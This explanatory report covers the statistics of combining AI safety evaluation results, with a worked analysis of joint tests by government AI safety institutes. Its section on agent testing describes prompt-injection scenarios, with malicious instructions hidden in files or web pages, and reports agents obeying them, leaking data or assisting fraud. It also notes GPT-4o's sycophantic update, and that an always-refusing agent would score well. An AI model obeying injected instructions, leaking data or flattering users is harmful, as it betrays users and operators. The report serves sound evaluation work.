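# Combining AI safety evaluation results across laboratories, evaluators and deployments without hiding their differences

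## How a pooled safety score hides variation

An AI safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something it should not do, such as explaining how to build a weapon, leaking a customer's data or carrying out a harmful task on request. Companies that develop AI systems run these evaluations before release, government institutes and outside auditors run their own, and businesses that deploy the systems collect further results from daily use. To get an overall picture, people usually combine these results into a single score, such as an average, a grade or a pass rate. That score answers some questions correctly but is misleading for others, as simple arithmetic can show.

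### From test items to a rate

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes the steps that most evaluations follow. The evaluator, the person or organisation that runs the test, gives the system a set of tasks with several examples of each, scores every example (often 1 or 0) and combines the scores into a summary figure. In a safety test, the examples, or items, are typically prompts. The system responds to each prompt, a scoring rule sorts the responses into safe and unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses is the unsafe rate. The sorting may be done by a human reader or by a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's response is safe. When results come from daily use, the items are the tasks users bring to the system.

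A unit is a laboratory, an evaluator, or a deployment that contributes a group of results. A deployment is one setting where a system is in use, such as a bank's help desk. A pooled average is one number computed from the results of several units.

### Why two results differ

If one laboratory reports an unsafe rate of 2% and another reports 5%, the gap may come from differences between the systems, differences between the evaluators' methods, or sampling error, which is the uncertainty in each result from testing a limited number of items. Usually all three are present.

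Safety scores can vary widely between models. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested twenty models in the same ten safety domains, and the share of safe responses ranged from 52.4% for Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The same procedure scored all twenty, so most of that gap probably comes from differences between the models.

A scoring method can suit one model better than another, so the choice of method can change which model ranks higher. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has multiple-choice questions that an evaluator can score either by extracting the chosen answer from the model's written response or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports results for both methods. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on its written answers and 86.6% on the probabilities,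 while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Qwen3.6 is therefore about 40 points ahead under the first method and about 27 points behind under the second. RedSage-Bench tests cybersecurity ability and not safe behaviour, but safety scores also depend on the scoring method.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how the judge affects scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judge models scored 141 responses from four tested models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. About 94% of the responses were plainly safe, but the judges could not agree whether the refusals in the other 6% were adequate. The sample is small, and a different panel of judges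 would change these percentages, but the overall pattern held when any one of the three judges was dropped.

The wording of the judges' instructions mattered very little in Messing's data, but the wording of the harmful request itself can affect safety results. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, rephrased requests without changing their meaning, for instance by translating them into another language and back. They found variation that an evaluator cannot detect by running one wording many times.

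Sampling error is the best understood of the three sources. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of items that the evaluator could have used. If p is the observed rate and n the number of items, the standard error of a pass/fail score is then

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. An unsafe rate of 12% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about one percentage point, which gives an interval from 10% to 14%. On 50 items the same 12% amounts to six unsafe responses, and the interval stretches from roughly 3% to 21%. (With so few failures the formula is itself only rough.) Items that resemble one another carry less information than their number suggests. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard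 error tripled once the calculation allowed for the grouping.

Whether all this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. An evaluator who claims only the first can ignore the uncertainty that comes from which questions were included. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider set, because users will not limit themselves to the test prompts.

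Scoring more items reduces sampling error but not error from the evaluator's method. If a lenient judge model scores ten thousand responses, the average will be precise but still too lenient. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that didn't account for the choice of judge and prompt missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed around an inaccurate estimate.

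If every unit could test an unlimited number of items, sampling error would vanish and any remaining differences would be real. The standard deviation of the units' true values is the between-unit spread, written τ (tau). The idea comes from meta-analysis, which combines results from separate medical trials, and several methods exist for estimating τ from the observed results. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, show why the average is no substitute for τ. They constructed two sets of ten trials of a blood-pressure drug, with the same average effect, −0.33 (a negative number is a benefit), and the same confidence interval, −0.48 to −0.18. The trials in one set differed only by chance, but in the other set 71% of the variation was real. The plausible range for the effect in a single setting there ran from −0.76 to 0.09, so the drug might do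 nothing in some settings.

A large τ alone is not enough to determine why results differ. Cochrane, whose handbook guides much of the work on combining medical trials, warns that it is very difficult in practice to tell whether trials disagree because their patients and treatments differed or because their methods did. The problem is worse where each AI laboratory tests its own model by its own method. The model and the method then change together from one laboratory to the next, and no calculation on the reported rates can separate their effects.

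### Dilution

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an AI agent in five deployments. Four of them handle 10,000 tasks each, and 0.5% of those tasks end in an unsafe action. The fifth handles 1,000 tasks, and 12% of them end in one. The four large deployments produce 200 unsafe actions and the small one produces 120, so the pooled rate is 320 in 41,000 tasks, or 0.78%.

This average is weighted by volume, so every task counts the same and a deployment counts in proportion to its tasks. If every deployment counts equally, whatever its size, the average is 2.8%. Both averages are correct, but the manager of the fifth deployment could not learn from either that 12% of its tasks go wrong. The median, at 0.5%, is even further from that rate.

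Adding a confidence interval to the pooled score does not reveal this variation. Miller's formula, applied to all 41,000 tasks together, gives an interval of about 0.70% to 0.87%. None of the five deployments has a rate inside that interval, even though its narrowness suggests a careful measurement. Cochrane criticizes medical summaries that assume one common effect for the same reason, because the figure may describe an effect that exists in no actual population.

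*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented trial in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three groups of 10 patients and an effect of 1 in three groups of 100. The effect averages 1.4 across patients and 3 across groups. For simple differences like these, the two averages differ only when the effect is correlated with group size. Likewise, if small deployments are no more or less safe than large ones, the average unsafe rate is the same whether or not deployments are weighted by size. But there are reasons to expect safety to vary with size. Kahan and colleagues note that staffing and experience differ between large and small hospitals, and a deployment with few users may similarly get less attention from engineers.

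A single system's overall score can also hide poor results in particular categories. In Burnell's example, a program classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.7% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports that the model GLM-4-9B averaged 0.61 over the safety benchmark's multi-turn conversations but −0.85 on its two weakest categories. Across the thirteen models tested, the median gap between the overall average and the two weakest categories was 0.73 points.

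Anyone with the results for each item can break them down to see the variation behind a pooled score, but few people have those results. Burnell cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

A small unit can look unsafe by chance. If the fifth deployment had handled only 50 tasks, a rate of 12% might have been bad luck, and a list of the worst units would mostly contain the smallest ones. Statisticians often correct for this with partial pooling, which moves each unit's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the unit has less data.

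### Cancellation

In another invented case, a company adds a safety filter to two deployments of 10,000 tasks each, both with an unsafe rate of 4%. The rate falls to 2% in the first deployment but rises to 6% in the second, where the filter confuses the agent. The total is 800 unsafe actions both before and after the change, so the average effect is zero. The company should keep the filter in the first deployment and remove it from the second, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the filter does nothing.

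An effect that differs from unit to unit is an interaction. Equal weighting helped reveal the problem in the previous example, but it doesn't help here, because the two deployments are the same size and both averages are zero. Similarly, in the RedSage-Bench figures, changing the scoring method raised Gemma-4's score by 41 points and lowered Qwen3.6's by 27, so the average of the two rose by only 7. When effects point in different directions, Cochrane advises that quoting any average may be misleading, and lists leaving the results uncombined as one option.

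### Changed case mix

The pooled rate can improve even when every unit gets worse. In another invented example, a company runs a low-risk and a high-risk deployment and compares two periods.

| | Tasks before | Unsafe before | Tasks after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk deployment | 5,000 | 1% (50) | 9,000 | 1.5% (135) |
| High-risk deployment | 5,000 | 10% (500) | 1,000 | 12% (120) |
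| Both together | 10,000 | 5.5% (550) | 10,000 | 2.55% (255) |

The unsafe rate rose in both deployments, but the pooled rate fell by more than half because the case mix, the share of low-risk and high-risk work, changed when 4,000 tasks moved to the low-risk deployment. If the tasks had stayed evenly split, the pooled rate would have been 6.75% at the new unsafe rates.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when early data showed a higher death rate among known cases in Italy than in China, although the rate was higher in China within every age group. A pooled rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and the two countries, like the two periods in the table, had different weights. A reversal requires both differences between groups and a change in their mix, so it cannot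 occur if an evaluator holds the mix constant. It also cannot occur if the highest rate in one period is below the lowest rate in the other. In simulations with randomly generated tables, no more than about 3% showed a reversal, but this is reassuring only if tasks move between deployments at random, and companies have good reason to move them deliberately.

Whether the split figures are the right ones depends on why the mix changed, and the encyclopedia states firmly that the numbers alone are not enough to decide. If the 4,000 tasks moved because of a seasonal swing in demand, the pooled fall has nothing to do with the system, and the separate rates correctly show that it got worse. If instead the company changed the system so that it hands dangerous work over to people, and easier work filled the gap, the shift is part of the change's effect, and an analyst who compares only within deployments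 will miss it.

AI researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) studied whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The aggregate results showed no such effect, but a breakdown by context showed that bias worsened significantly in ambiguous situations for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but the encyclopedia's definition requires the pattern to change in all the groups, and here it changed in only some. The finding looks more like dilution or cancellation. The difference matters because holding the mix of groups constant removes Simpson's paradox but not dilution or cancellation.

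### When the average is the right answer

Some questions are about the total. If a regulator wants to know how many unsafe actions the five deployments in the first example produced, the answer is 320, which is a volume-weighted rate of 0.78%. At that rate, we would expect about 78,000 unsafe actions in ten million tasks split among the deployments in the same proportions. Kahan and colleagues take the same view in medicine. For a hospital programme meant to reduce deaths, the average per patient is of most interest because it gives the effect on the population. If the aim is to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average per doctor may also matter. Likewise, an equal-weight average of AI deployments suits questions about operators, such as how well a typical operator keeps its system under control.

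Pooling is also right when the units do not truly differ. If four evaluators test the same model by the same method on equally many items, and their results differ only by chance, the combined figure has half the standard error of any single result.

Even for total harm, the volume-weighted rate is suitable only if two conditions hold. The unsafe actions must be about equally serious, because a count gives the same weight to a rude reply and a leaked medical file. The volumes must also reflect how much each system is used. Evaluators choose how many items to run based on their time and budget, so a rate pooled over their tests gives an institute that ran 10,000 prompts ten times the weight of one that ran 1,000, regardless of how many people use the systems they tested.

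## Three government institutes test the same model

If several evaluators test the same model, their scores can differ only because of their methods or chance. Government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tried this in October and November 2024, in a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that test advanced AI. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. Its developer, Meta, publishes the trained model's files so that others can run it themselves.

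The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the pilot as a proof of concept. Its members wanted to learn how to test a model jointly, so they did not mind using public benchmarks on which strong models already scored close to the maximum. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer, and the institutes used it to see whether the model makes answers up. (The US institute also ran a test in fourteen languages, on which the model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, but the network gives no British or Singaporean scores to compare.)

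| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, written reasoning, prescriptive instructions |

### A bug in one maths score

The three institutes used nearly the same method on GSM8K. Each put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting). The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. With 1,319 test problems, Singapore's score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

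The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to token limits, which cap the length of the model's text, and output parsing, in which a program finds the final answer in that text. A correct solution counts as wrong if the limit cuts the reasoning off before the last line or the program looks for the number in the wrong place. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

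The correction raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points but the average of the three scores by only 2.1, from 93.7% to 95.8%. Both averages are believable for a strong model, so a reader who saw only the 93.7% would have had no reason to suspect a bug. If all ten members of the network had taken part, the same correction would have moved the average by about 0.6 points. A fault in one evaluator's software therefore gets harder to notice in the average as more evaluators join.

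Comparing the separate scores has a weakness too, because it can miss an error that all the teams share. The teams looked for a bug because their scores disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty parser, they would have got the same wrong score, and probably nobody would have read the transcripts.

Faults of this kind are still common. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a shared format for evaluation results, reports a rerun of three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compares the new scores with the official ones item by item. On some benchmarks the two runs used different sets of items, which the researchers traced to a change in row order in the data-processing software. They also found empty and truncated responses. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the item scores matched, and the rest looked like ordinary randomness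 in the model's output. An evaluator who has only two overall percentages can't tell these causes apart.

### Different prompts for reading comprehension

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed by even more, but here the institutes had chosen to use different methods. The F1 score compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave). UK AISI's *SQuAD* explains that the benchmark has more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, which crowdworkers wrote to look like the answerable ones, and that a model must decline to answer them. Instructions on when to decline could therefore affect the scores a great deal.

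The UK and Singapore teams gave the model basic instructions and did not ask for written reasoning. The US team asked for reasoning, gave prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark. The US team's F1 score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's.

Debugging could not close this gap, because nobody had made a mistake. Which score to use depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, for instance because the ability is dangerous, needs the score from the best prompt. A business that will use short, plain prompts should expect something closer to the UK's result. The average, 77.8, is not the figure either of them needs.

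In July 2026 the network, by then the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published guidance on this choice. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators score all responses in the same way, but allows them to prompt each model differently to find its best performance. Evaluators should tune their prompts on separate questions from those used for the final score, because otherwise part of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to the test. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

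Three scores are also too few to show which part of the prompt mattered. The US and UK prompts differed in both the reasoning and the instructions, so the 9.4-point difference could come from either or both. Singapore's prompt had four examples and the UK's had none, but different teams ran the two tests on their own set-ups, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. If each institute had run all three prompts, the nine scores would have shown how much depended on the prompt and how much on the institute.

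### Pooling the reading scores

The three F1 scores have a mean of 77.8 and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Singapore's score is close to the mean, but the other two are more than four points away from it.

Statisticians often give precise results more weight. Inverse-variance pooling weights each result by 1 divided by its squared standard error. Singapore reported no uncertainty, so only the UK and US results can be pooled this way. The network does not define its ± figures, but they are almost certainly standard errors. For GSM8K's 1,319 problems, Miller's formula gives standard errors of 0.6 for the UK score and 0.5 for the US score. For the 11,873 questions in SQuAD2.0's public development set, it gives 0.4 and 0.3 if we treat each answer as either right or wrong. All four values match the reported figures. Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, also reports standard errors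 by default, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*.

The UK's weight is then 1/0.4² = 6.25 and the US weight is 1/0.3² = 11.1. The pooled score is 79.3, with a standard error of 1/√(6.25 + 11.1) = 0.24 and a 95% confidence interval from 78.8 to 79.8. This estimate is precise, but it is 6.0 points above the UK's score and 3.4 points below the US score, so it doesn't describe the model's performance with either prompt.

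The weights are also odd. The US result counts almost twice as much as the UK's, although the ± figures are consistent with both institutes using the same number of questions. The US standard error is smaller only because the formula gives smaller errors as scores approach 100%. The same happens near 0%. If an analyst pools unsafe rates this way, the evaluators who found the fewest failures get the most weight, and they may include those with the weakest tests.

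Inverse-variance pooling assumes that both institutes measured the same true value. A random-effects model drops that assumption and describes each result as

result = μ + u + e

where μ is the average true value over all units, u is the amount by which this unit's true value differs from μ, and e is sampling error. The standard deviation of u is τ, the between-unit spread.

Cochran's Q tests whether τ could be zero. For each result, we square its distance from the pooled score and multiply by its weight, and Q is the sum. If k results differ only by chance, Q is k − 1 on average. For the UK and US scores it should therefore be about 1, but it is 6.25 × 6.0² + 11.1 × 3.4², or about 353. The related figure I² is the share of the variation that sampling error does not explain:

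I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here it is 99.7%. (The 71% in the blood-pressure example was an I².)

I² can be high even when the results are close together. If two institutes measured scores of 77 and 78 with standard errors of 0.05, I² would be 99.5%, although a one-point gap would rarely matter. τ measures the size of the disagreement. A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the results minus their average squared standard error. For the UK and US results that is 44.2 − 0.1, so τ is about 6.6 points.

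The random-effects model then adds τ² to each squared standard error before it calculates the weights. Since τ² is much larger than either squared standard error, the two weights become nearly equal. The pooled score is 78.0, and its standard error rises from 0.24 to 4.7. This result reflects the uncertainty better than 79.3 ± 0.24 does, because results from two institutes provide little evidence about what a typical institute would find.

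Because the institutes all used the same questions, an unusually hard set would lower all their scores together, so that part of the standard error does not apply to the gap between two institutes. Q therefore tends to understate how far evaluators differ when they share a test set. This doesn't matter when Q is 353, but it could matter for the final GSM8K scores, where the UK is 1.6 points below the US, or about 21 problems. If the two scores came from independent sets of problems, this gap would be borderline. Since the problems were the same, it more likely reflects a remaining difference in method, and comparing the results problem by problem could show whether it does.

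### Why three institutes are too few

A reader may want to know what score another institute would get. The random-effects model answers with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value for a new unit. The range from −0.76 to 0.09 for the blood-pressure drug was one. The usual formula, which Riley and colleagues also give, is

pooled score ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the pooled score and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of units. It comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With two institutes there are no degrees of freedom left, and the interval does not exist.

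With three institutes, t is 12.7. If we assume that Singapore's standard error was 0.4, like the UK's, then τ is 4.7 and the prediction interval for SQuAD2.0 runs from 9 to 147, although scores can't exceed 100. Some statisticians use k − 1 degrees of freedom instead, which gives a range from 54 to 101. Both ranges are so wide that they are of almost no use to an institute about to run the benchmark.

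The intervals are so wide because three results are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Under the usual assumption that true values follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for τ goes from about 2.5 to 30 points. If ten institutes had produced the same standard deviation of 4.7, the interval would go from 3.2 to 8.6. A better estimate of how much evaluators differ requires more evaluators, since sampling error was already small and adding test questions would hardly narrow the interval.

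Another objection to using τ here at all is that the model treats the institutes as a random draw from a wider population, but the teams varied their prompts on purpose. The τ of 4.7 largely reflects how differently they decided to prompt. On GSM8K, where the same three institutes prompted in much the same way, τ was about 3.3 with the bug and 0.7 without it. (These figures use a standard error for Singapore of 0.8 with the bug and 0.5 without it.) So a reader should not apply a τ from one exercise to another without checking what the evaluators had agreed on beforehand.

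### Ring tests and proficiency tests

Chemists, engineers and medical laboratories have long had to check whether their measurements agree. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposed that AI researchers borrow from metrology, the science of measurement, and treat a benchmark as an instrument. It points out that nobody in other sciences would report a weight without the precision of the scale, but AI researchers often compare two systems without checking whether the benchmark is precise enough to detect the difference between them.

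To measure precision across laboratories, an organiser runs a ring test, also called a round-robin or interlaboratory test. Several laboratories measure portions of the same material by the same written method, and each repeats the measurement. The international standard ISO 5725 distinguishes two kinds of precision. Repeatability is the agreement between results when one laboratory measures again with the same equipment and staff within a short time. Reproducibility is the agreement when laboratory, equipment and staff all change but the method stays the same. The two are related by

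s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

where s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation and s_L is the spread between laboratories, which plays the same role as τ.

The pilot was only partly a ring test, because the institutes followed nearly the same method on GSM8K but different methods on SQuAD2.0. The standard deviation of their corrected GSM8K scores, 0.9 points, is therefore a crude estimate of reproducibility, but the 4.7 points on SQuAD2.0 are not reproducibility in the sense of ISO 5725. Repeatability cannot be estimated for either benchmark, because the network gives only one score per institute and benchmark. The ± figures are no substitute, because they estimate how much a score would change with other questions, whereas repeatability concerns asking the same questions again. Asking the same questions again can also change the score. NAAIMES warns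 that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should always select the most probable next word, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

A ring test examines a method. To examine the laboratories, an organiser runs a proficiency test. Laboratories receive samples, measure them as they would in routine work and report back without knowing the right answer. ISO 13528, the standard for the statistics, gives each laboratory a z-score:

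z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value (the organiser's best estimate of the true value), and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A z-score with an absolute value of up to 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more calls for action.

Suppose an organiser had run GSM8K as a proficiency test, with the median score as the assigned value and a σ of one point. Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of −4.9, the UK's 0 and the US's 1.6, so the bug would have been obvious immediately. After the correction, the median is 96.2 and no z-score is further from zero than −1.4.

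This works only if the organiser fixes σ beforehand. If the organiser instead calculates the mean and standard deviation from the three results, the faulty result pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation. Singapore's z-score is then −1.1, which looks harmless. With three participants, a z-score calculated this way cannot exceed 1.15 in either direction, however large the error.

On SQuAD2.0, a σ of one point would give the UK a z-score of −4.2 and the US one of 5.2. Both are large enough to require action, although neither team made an error. A model has an F1 score only for a particular prompt, whereas a blood sample contains the same amount of glucose whichever method the laboratory uses. Chemists have a similar problem with dietary fibre. What counts as fibre in a food depends on the procedure that extracts it, so laboratories have to agree on the procedure before they can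 meaningfully compare results.

Proficiency tests also forbid participants to compare results before reporting them, because a laboratory could then adjust its own result to match. The institutes deliberately broke this rule in the pilot by meeting every week and debugging their code together, which was the right way to find the bug. But the agreement between their corrected scores is weaker evidence than three independent matching results would have been, since the teams had a reason to keep looking for errors until the scores agreed. An exercise can both find bugs and test whether independent results agree if the organiser publishes the first results alongside the corrected ones, as the network did for Singapore.

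### A reference sample for an AI model

The organiser of a chemical ring test makes sure that every portion is alike and stays stable in transit. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a fixed copy of the model's files, with a digital fingerprint so each institute can confirm it has the same copy. Llama 3.1 405B could serve as the shared model, but the files alone are not enough. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists model version, hosting and quantization among the details that can change a score. Quantization means storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. An institute that rents the model from a cloud provider may not know which form it gets, and NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A complete reference sample would also include the serving software and its settings.

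Closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's service, are harder to keep unchanged between tests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that in April 2025 an unannounced update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, which invalidated earlier evaluations of its persona. If one institute had tested the model before the update and another after it, they would have tested different versions under the same name. The institutes could reduce this risk by testing on the same days, or the developer could promise to keep one version unchanged throughout the exercise.

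An organiser could also send out recorded responses instead of a model. Each institute would score the same few hundred transcripts, for which experts had already agreed the correct scores. This would test the scoring step alone and give the organiser an assigned value that does not depend on the participants. It would have exposed a faulty parser within minutes but missed a token limit, which affects responses as the model writes them, so a full check needs both the recorded responses and the model.

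### Joint testing since the pilot

In the network's next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, members tested whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The institute's summary of the lessons mentions imperfect translation, the limits of automatic scoring and the subjective judgement that scoring involves. In a later 2025 exercise on AI agents, not every member ran its own tests. The lead institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The number of institutes on a joint report can therefore exceed the number of independent measurements in it.

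In 2026 the network has mostly worked on common guidance. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded agreement that evaluations should be repeatable in principle and include estimates of uncertainty. Further guidance followed in July at a meeting in Seoul. It covers automated tests, mainly of what models can do, and leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it offers no method for combining scores from several institutes. Members plan to agree on further practices, particularly for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

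Of the joint tests since the pilot, the closest to a ring test involved only two members, Singapore and South Korea. They examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office and customer-service tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gave the first account in January. The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), explains that both institutes used the same scenarios but built their testing software independently.

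In the Korean institute's runs of two scenarios, agents completed 81.4% to 100% of the tasks correctly, but their safety scores were only 60.8% to 88.9%. In the Singaporean institute's runs of another scenario, two models completed every task correctly but never handled the data fully safely. Checking whether the two institutes agree would require both institutes' scores for the same model on the same scenario, and these figures come from different scenarios. Because the institutes' software was independent, a bug in one version would be unlikely to appear in the other. But a gap between the two scores could again come from a bug or from a deliberate difference in method, and the teams would have to read each other's logs to find out which.

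## Two AI agents tested in nine languages

The network's third joint exercise, from July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. It examined how safely agents behave in different languages and how well judge models can assess them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results the following January. In the 2024 pilot, results differed because of the institutes' software. This time, Singapore's institute ran the main tests for every language on one platform, which removed that source of difference. But the institutes divided the languages among themselves, so results can still differ because of the human annotators.

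### What counted as a pass

The tasks covered two risks, fraud and the leakage of sensitive information. The institutes took most of them from public benchmarks and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no real money moved when an agent transferred stolen funds. The report does not name the agents, which it calls Model A (a larger, closed model) and Model B (a smaller one with publicly available files). Each agent received 156 tasks per language, in three scenarios.

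| Scenario | Fraud tasks | Leakage tasks | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 64 | 29 | refuses outright |
| Harmless request, with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page | 13 | 25 | does the task without obeying the hidden instruction |
| Harmless request that is unclear or easy to handle unsafely | 0 | 25 | completes the task safely or asks for clarification |

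In one task of the last kind, the user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. An agent fails if it refuses a harmless request or if it cannot operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures, the second of these, so the pass rate measures both safety and competence.

Model A passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. Model B passed between about 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. A useless agent that refused every request would pass all 93 malicious tasks and fail the other 63. Its pass rate would be 60%, which is higher than Model A's in any language.

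### Differences behind the averages

Fraud and leakage tasks had nearly the same pass rate, about 35%, averaged over both models and all languages. But malicious requests made up 83% of the fraud tasks and only 37% of the leakage tasks, and within a single scenario the two pass rates could differ widely. On malicious requests in English, Model A passed 58% of the fraud tasks and 31% of the leakage tasks. With hidden instructions, it passed 31% of the fraud tasks and 84% of the leakage tasks.

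The gap between the models also varied by risk. In French, their pass rates on fraud were nearly equal, at 44% for Model A and 45% for Model B, but on leakage Model A passed 57% and Model B 24%.

English appeared slightly safer than the other languages, with an average pass rate of about 40%. This advantage came from Model A, which passed 57% in English against its mean of 46%. Model B passed 24% in English, close to its mean of 23%. France's institute reported that Model A's pass rate fell from 60% in English to 51% in French, while Model B's rose from 24% to 35%. These opposite changes nearly cancelled out in the average of the two models, which was 42% in English and 43% in French.

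Some passes may not reflect safe behaviour. Model B did 8 points better on leakage in Farsi than in English, mostly because it obeyed fewer hidden instructions. Canada's institute suspects the model was less able to follow instructions in Farsi, since tool calls also failed more often in that language. If so, a more capable version could be less safe.

Comparing the same tasks in two languages gives stronger evidence than comparing two overall rates. South Korea's institute matched 239 English responses with their Korean counterparts. Both responses passed in 62 pairs and both failed in 118. Only the English response passed in 50 pairs, and only the Korean one passed in 9. If the language made no difference, we would expect the 59 pairs with differing results to split about evenly.

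Even in this comparison, a language's pass rate depends partly on how strict its annotators were. Seah and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same response, and that some were more willing than others to mark a response as impossible to classify. Model A's English pass rate is also 57% in the Canadian institute's chapter but 60% in the French institute's, probably because the institutes counted unclassifiable responses differently.

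### Where the judge models disagreed with people

Two other models, C and D, judged every response. Model C's judgments differed from the human annotators' on 15% to 36% of responses, depending on the language, and Model D's on 23% to 41%. The institutes' chapters give separate figures for the two risks in several languages.

| Language | Model C, fraud | Model C, leakage | Model D, fraud | Model D, leakage |
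|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

Some of these figures lie above the overall ranges. Those ranges leave out responses the annotators could not classify, but at least the Mandarin chapter seems to have counted them. Model D's developer claims support only for English, but the model disagreed with people no more often in French or Korean than in English. A developer's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to which languages a judge model will work in.

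The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, but a judge sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

A judge can also be lenient in one scenario and strict in another. Japan's institute compared one judge with the human annotators by scenario. Its percentages for Model A in English correspond to these counts:

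| Scenario | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Unclear or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge passed 15 more malicious requests than people did, and 15 fewer tasks with hidden instructions. These differences cancelled out, so the overall pass rates were both 56%, even though the judge disagreed with people on at least 30 tasks. An evaluator who validated the judge by comparing overall pass rates would find no error. If the evaluator then used the judge on a test with only malicious requests, the result would overstate the agent's pass rate by 16 points.

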